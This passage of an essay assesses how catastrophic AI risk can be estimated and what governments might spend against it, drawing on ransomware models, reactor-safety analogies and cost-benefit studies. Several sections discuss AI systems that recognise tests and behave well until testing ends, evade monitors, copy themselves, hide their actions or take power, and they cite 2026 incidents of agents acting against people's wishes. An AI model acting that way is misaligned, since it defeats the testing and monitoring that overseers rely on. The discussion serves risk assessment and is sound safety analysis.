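(The $102 million above is a simple product and these figures come from simulations, so subtracting one from the other would not give the effect of AI.)

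The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, and the range leaves out the disagreement with the human experts. Some results also seem to come from the method. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to make attackers less dangerous, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the ones they started from. Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to estimate the danger of language models is somewhat circular.

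Murray and colleagues say that nobody should base decisions on their exact numbers yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which ones are wrong, which is an advantage over a single figure for p(doom). Someone who thinks $102 million is too low can argue that the estimate should assume more gangs or costlier attacks, and better data could show who is right.

This is still far short of a catastrophe. California law counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even at the top of the range, the ransomware losses come from many separate attacks that cost around $1 million each. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model rare extreme losses separately, although those may account for much of the expected harm.

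### Why AI may not divide into parts

An engineer can assess a power grid by listing its generators, lines and breakers and combining their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that a modern AI system has no such parts. Its behaviour comes from training rather than being designed piece by piece, and researchers can so far explain only a little of its inner workings. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

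Adaptation makes catastrophic risk from AI harder to measure than the risk of a valve failing, because criminals look for new ways to break in and a capable AI system might find ways around its restrictions that its developers never considered. Defenders adapt too. The model by Murray and colleagues may overestimate losses because it omits defenders' responses, and may underestimate them because it omits new kinds of attack. New attacks are especially hard to account for with a method that starts from a baseline without AI and multiplies that baseline to estimate AI's effect. If amateurs never attack nuclear fuel plants today, the baseline is zero, so the estimate stays at zero even if AI makes such attacks possible.

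The record also goes out of date before it is long enough to use. In May 2024 a leading model solved 12.5 per cent of one of the two sets of hacking tasks. By October 2025 another solved 55 per cent, and developers have released much more capable systems since. Reactor engineers could combine decades of experience from similar plants, but a year of safe operation by one AI model is weak evidence about its successor.

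Then there are shared causes. Suppose a developer has three tests for a dangerous tendency, and each misses it one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the system can tell when it is being tested and behaves well until the tests are over. The chance that all three miss the danger becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051

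or about one in 20. Adding a fourth test hardly changes this. Most current models ignore such links and treat their parameters as independent. Estimating the links is laborious, since ten parameters form 45 pairs, and there are seldom any data on them.

Critics made similar complaints about the Reactor Safety Study, but reactor engineers could find their mistakes through experience. If a model of AI catastrophe omitted the most important pathway, nobody might notice until the catastrophe happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many of these models' estimates as lower bounds on the risk, because the models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

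### Misuse and loss of control

These problems are much more serious for some dangers than for others. The table compares the ransomware scenario with one in which AI systems take power from people.

| | Ransomware | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Criminal groups that police and security firms have studied | AI systems more capable than any that have been studied |
| How often | Estimates from known victims | No past attempts on that scale |
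| Whether each step works | Trials with and without AI help | Tests that the system may recognise as tests |
| Size of the harm | Surveys of past victims | No past case |
| Check on the total | Recorded ransom payments | None |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the route to extinction into five stages: an AI system does some harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each stage needs its own evidence, because proof that AI can cause serious damage does not show that nobody would survive it. They give no probability for the whole sequence. They offer a formula for the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed unit. Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a similar chain, but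 all of them were judgements.

Some misuse is nearly as hard to measure as loss of control. Researchers cannot run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers, and biological attacks have no shared catalogue of steps like the one Murray and colleagues used for cyber attacks. Some steps towards loss of control, however, can be tested, such as whether a system can get past a monitor or copy itself to another computer. If a system clearly cannot do something that every route to a takeover requires, the probabilities of the other steps hardly matter. METR's reviewers relied mostly on this kind of reasoning when they judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low. But a system may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right way to bring out the ability.

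### Incidents as precursors

Engineers learn a great deal from accidents that almost happen. In the earlier example of a reactor with two backup pumps, suppose the normal cooling and the first pump fail, but the second pump works. Engineers can still calculate how likely core damage was once the first pump had failed. The chance was 1 in 100 if the pumps fail independently, and about 1 in 9 if a tenth of failures disable both pumps. This event is a precursor because it completes part of a known route to the accident and the engineers know what was left to stop it.

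The incidents with malicious AI agents that Axios reported in September 2026 show that systems in use sometimes act against people's wishes, which some sceptics had regarded as speculation about the future. But calling these incidents precursors of a takeover is premature, because nobody can say which safeguards still stood between any one of them and a catastrophe, or how likely each safeguard was to fail.

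The incidents can still change an estimate. Suppose a researcher thinks a monitoring system is equally likely to miss one violation in ten or one in 1,000, which gives an average miss rate of about 5 per cent. An audit of ten violations then finds that the monitor missed at least one. The researcher should now be about 98 per cent sure that the monitor misses one in ten, which raises the average to nearly 10 per cent. If a takeover requires the monitor to fail, and the audit doesn't change the estimates for the other steps, the estimated chance of a takeover also roughly doubles. Someone who began at 5 per cent moves to about 10 per cent, and someone who began at one in a million moves to about one in 500,000, so their estimates still differ by a factor of 50,000.

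Even this requires better records than most incidents leave. Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are poorly documented, that databases often omit what the AI system actually did, and that developers have reasons to publicise successes rather than failures. A count of incidents also means little without the number of tasks AI agents carried out. Twenty incidents in a million tasks would be far more worrying than twenty in a billion. A rise from one year to the next might only reflect wider use or more honest reporting.

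People are most likely to notice incidents in which an AI system blundered, but the takeover that Carlsmith describes would involve systems competent enough to avoid notice until it was too late. A fall in the number of visible incidents could therefore mean that systems had become safer, or that they had become better at hiding what they do. The incidents of 2026 are useful evidence about particular safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on access, but much weaker evidence about whether humanity could permanently lose control.

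### What would narrow the disagreement

Modellers could start by testing one step at a time. Companies already run trials in which novices attempt a hacking task with and without an AI system's help. If a model predicts that help will raise the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent, a trial with about 40 people in each group will usually detect the difference. Modellers should publish the prediction before the trial, because otherwise they could adjust the model to fit the results.

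They could then predict how often smaller incidents will happen. A prediction is only useful if it is narrow enough to be proved wrong. A predicted yearly loss of between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion is compatible with almost any outcome, but a forecast of 10 to 20 successful attacks of a defined type would be a real test if someone counted them reliably. Jackson and colleagues suggest a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for American aviation, which receives reports from people who might hesitate to go directly to a regulator. They also want legal protection for companies that disclose dangers in good faith.

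A record of successful predictions would answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to AI forecasts. Repeated failures should make defenders less willing to quote the models' results. It would help if both sides said beforehand how much a given result would change their views.

A record of small AI incidents is more useful for estimating the risk of a takeover the more steps the two have in common. Both would require an AI system to evade its monitors, so a model that predicts this well for small incidents can help estimate the takeover risk. But a takeover would also require AI systems to keep power while governments and armies tried to get it back. Counting small incidents doesn't test that step, and people who agree about every earlier step could still give very different estimates of the total risk.

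## Whether governments should act on such arguments

Some sceptics think that a government needs a better justification than a donor, even when both rely on the same probability. A donor who gives to AI safety based on a guess risks only their own money, whereas a government spends other people's money and can forbid people to do things.

### Reasons that citizens can reject

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone can ignore a prediction about a horse race, so the forecaster doesn't have to explain it. But a government that acts on a forecast owes an explanation to everyone it affects, and it can give one only if the forecaster has explained the number.

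A government's explanation for a policy matters most when the policy imposes a large burden and a few people bear most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. Companies and researchers who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a disputed future danger.

This objection would hold even if the forecast were right. A forecaster with excellent intuition might correctly put the risk from AI at 10 per cent, but a government can't justify acting on that figure to people who disagree by telling them to trust the forecaster. By contrast, astronomers can explain a one-in-a-million asteroid risk, so a government can justify paying for telescopes.

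Some people who call worries about AI "Pascalian" have a similar complaint. They object to making law from argument alone, without a record of events to support it, which is much like Pascal's arguing for belief without evidence that God exists. They are not claiming that the probability is tiny, so telling them that it is 10 per cent does not answer the objection. But if governments wait for such a record, the evidence may come too late, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

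Defenders can also apply the principle to governments that don't intervene. Someone who reasonably believes that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone has not agreed to run that risk. A government that lets companies go ahead is relying on a lower estimate, which this person can reject. Much of the political dispute is about whether AI development is more like running a nuclear reactor, which operators must show is safe before they start it, or like publishing a book, which needs no permission. A better forecast would only partly settle that dispute.

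### Dangers on both sides

The strongest versions of the precautionary principle require governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that such a principle "leads in no direction at all". Strict regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle rules out both. For example, a government that closes nuclear plants for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal instead.

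A precaution against extinction may also carry a small risk of extinction. If a halt to AI development lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 10,000, but enforcing it raised the risk of a civilisation-ending war by the same amount, the overall risk would stay the same. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such restrictions to do more harm than good.

American security policy after the attacks of September 2001 shows what can happen when officials consider the danger of not acting but ignore the danger of acting. According to a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind called this the "one percent doctrine" and saw the same thinking behind the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Inspectors found no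 stockpiles of the weapons the government had warned about. The war killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

The doctrine differs from maximising expected value because it treats a small probability as a certainty. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, a 1 per cent chance of it means 1,000 expected deaths, so a response likely to kill more than 1,000 people does more harm than good on average. Treating the attack as certain makes a response that kills 99,000 look worthwhile. An official who followed the doctrine and faced 200 unrelated threats of this kind would respond to all of them at full strength, although on average only two would be real. Few defenders of work on existential risk endorse this reasoning, but a politician who hears that extinction has a 1 per cent chance may well slip into it.

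### What ordinary cost-benefit rules already allow

Governments routinely pay to reduce small risks of death without counting trillions of future people. A programme that cut every American's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, would save 34,000 lives on average in a population of 340 million. At $13 million per life, that would be worth about $440 billion.

The $13 million is what economists call the value of a statistical life. A typical person would pay about $1,300 to cut their own risk of death by one in 10,000, so 10,000 such people would together pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, which would raise the total to $483 billion. A government that values lives this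 highly might still find the $1 billion AI programme worth funding, even though bednets are a better use of charitable money. At the same odds, the programme would cost about $300,000 per life saved, counting only Americans.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply these rules to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. The calculation for the United States runs as follows:

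- The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years.
- It lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million each, the low end of the official range at the time, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
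- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, and officials discount it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, and this alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider most of these assumptions too cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a higher value of life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

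This answers the complaint that the argument depends on unborn people, but the argument still needs a probability. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on Ord's estimates, from which they calculate a risk of 1.85 per cent per decade. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it removes about a thirtieth of that risk. If the true risk were only a thirtieth as large, the package would have to eliminate it to break even. Their figure of 0.1 percentage points for the reduction in risk is also a judgement. They defend it by saying that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours.

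Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it does not need such guesses. Economists have estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is roughly 1 per cent. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic measures to cost.

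Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to ask governments for more than cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would in principle accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to imposing its policies.

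They also think longtermists would lose little by this restraint, because the most effective measures already pass the test and extra ones reduce risk by less and less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10 per cent chance that an escape ends civilisation, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape cut the total by 0.5 percentage points. If early detection has already halved the chance that an escape ends civilisation, the same laboratories cut it by only 0.25 points. Longtermists can try to persuade their fellow citizens to fund projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each per year, the government would have $1.65 billion a year to spend on such projects.

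### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches much larger sums. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a death rate of roughly 0.3 per cent.

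Jones's main case assumes a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI, ten years away, and gives no weight to future generations. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best amount for the country to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. When Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or the money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

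The larger figures look too high by Jones's own value of a life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to come from measuring the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the main case returns about 40 cents, so spending nothing would be better.

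That result depends on Jones's pessimism about how much danger spending can remove. In the main case, the first $310 billion removes about a third of 1 per cent of the danger, whereas Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion removes 1 per cent of it. If the best safety projects are anywhere near that effective, spending billions on AI safety is easy to justify. Spending hundreds of billions a year is much harder to justify if the risk is 1 per cent, but at 10 per cent the first dollar would return about $4 even on Jones's assumptions.

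### Catastrophes with no worst case

Cost-benefit analysts usually leave out outcomes that are worse and less likely than some cutoff. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that under some conditions no cutoff is safe.

The conditions involve a "fat tail", meaning that probabilities fall slowly as outcomes get worse. Suppose that climate change has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying 90 per cent of the world's consumption, a one in 10,000 chance of destroying 99 per cent and a one in 100,000 chance of destroying 99.9 per cent. On a common assumption about aversion to risk, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90 per cent of their consumption, 10,000 times as much after a 99 per cent loss and a million times as much after a 99.9 per cent loss. Multiplying each value by its probability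 gives 0.1, 1 and 10. The products keep growing, so the expected value of saving a dollar for the future has no limit.

Weitzman argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when evidence is limited. Scientists must estimate both the average outcome and how widely outcomes vary, and uncertainty about the spread makes extremes more likely than a bell curve implies. He used 22 studies and an allowance for gases released by thawing soils to estimate a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases eventually warms the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain".

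Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, which avoids the conclusion that society should pay an infinite price. The minimum depends on how much the survival of civilisation is worth, and the amount people should give up is very sensitive to that value. To avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of the end of civilisation, the formula implies that people should give up 83 per cent of their consumption if survival is worth 1,000 times consumption per person, but 33 per cent if it is worth 100 times. Weitzman admitted that his "generalized precautionary principle" might freeze all progress if taken too literally, and that remedies such as geoengineering could have fat tails of their own.

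*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also objects that Weitzman combines the 22 studies by averaging their extreme values instead of pooling their evidence. He thinks ice cores going back 400,000 years suggest that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide cannot exceed about 12°C. That limit would remove the infinite expected loss, but warming of 12°C could still be catastrophic.

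Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect what a government does, however much they add to the expected loss. He still thinks governments should pay careful attention to extreme events. *Testing the dismal theorem* checked the theorem against estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three climate-economy models did not support it, and the third did at low discount rates. A wider set of published estimates gave it qualified support.

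Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a narrower rule than the one he had rejected. He argues that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case, for three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and regulators sometimes face uncertainty, in which they cannot assign probabilities at all. Anyone who relies on expected value can accept the point about neglected losses, since it corrects a mistake without giving catastrophes extra weight. The point about uncertainty could justify going further, but it gives no clear guidance when the precaution might also cause a catastrophe.

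### Measures that pay either way

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures meet that standard, because the prospect of another Covid-19 is enough to justify them. Better software security and stricter laboratory safety practices plausibly meet it too.

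Sceptics and defenders agree on the need to gather evidence about AI. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the risk modellers at the workshop described earlier asked for much the same. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. These rules cost little compared with a ban, and they would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival.

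A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought their standard was incomplete, because policies should also be good enough if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair criticism of relying on reporting rules alone. If the risk is 10 per cent, a law that improves records of small incidents may do little to prevent the catastrophe.

More expensive measures must reduce risk more to be worth their cost. The table shows how much each would have to lower the chance of extinction, counting only the lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $13 million each, and ignoring discounting. The cost of the halt is invented for illustration.

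| Measure | Cost over ten years | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research and policy, at the top of Shulman and Thornley's range | $10 billion | 1 in 440,000 |
| 1 per cent of GDP a year | $3.1 trillion | 1 in 1,400 |
| A halt to AI development that costs 2 per cent of GDP a year | $6.2 trillion | 1 in 700 |
| 8 per cent of GDP a year | $25 trillion | 1 in 180 |

People who disagree widely about AI could therefore agree on the research but not on the halt. If the risk over the decade is 10 per cent, the halt needs to remove only about a seventieth of that risk to pass the test, but if the risk is 0.1 per cent, the halt fails even if it removes all of the risk.

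A halt would also delay the benefits of AI, which counts against it. The cost of the halt in the table is equivalent to about 477,000 American lives, or 1.6 per cent of the deaths that would normally occur in ten years. If AI would otherwise have prevented that many deaths through better medicine, the halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by twice as much to be justified.

Economists who have modelled this choice disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds that a planner acting for humanity might choose not to build AI that can do all human work if some risk of extinction always remains. The result reverses if people's well-being can rise without limit as they get richer. Jones, by contrast, reports from earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer.
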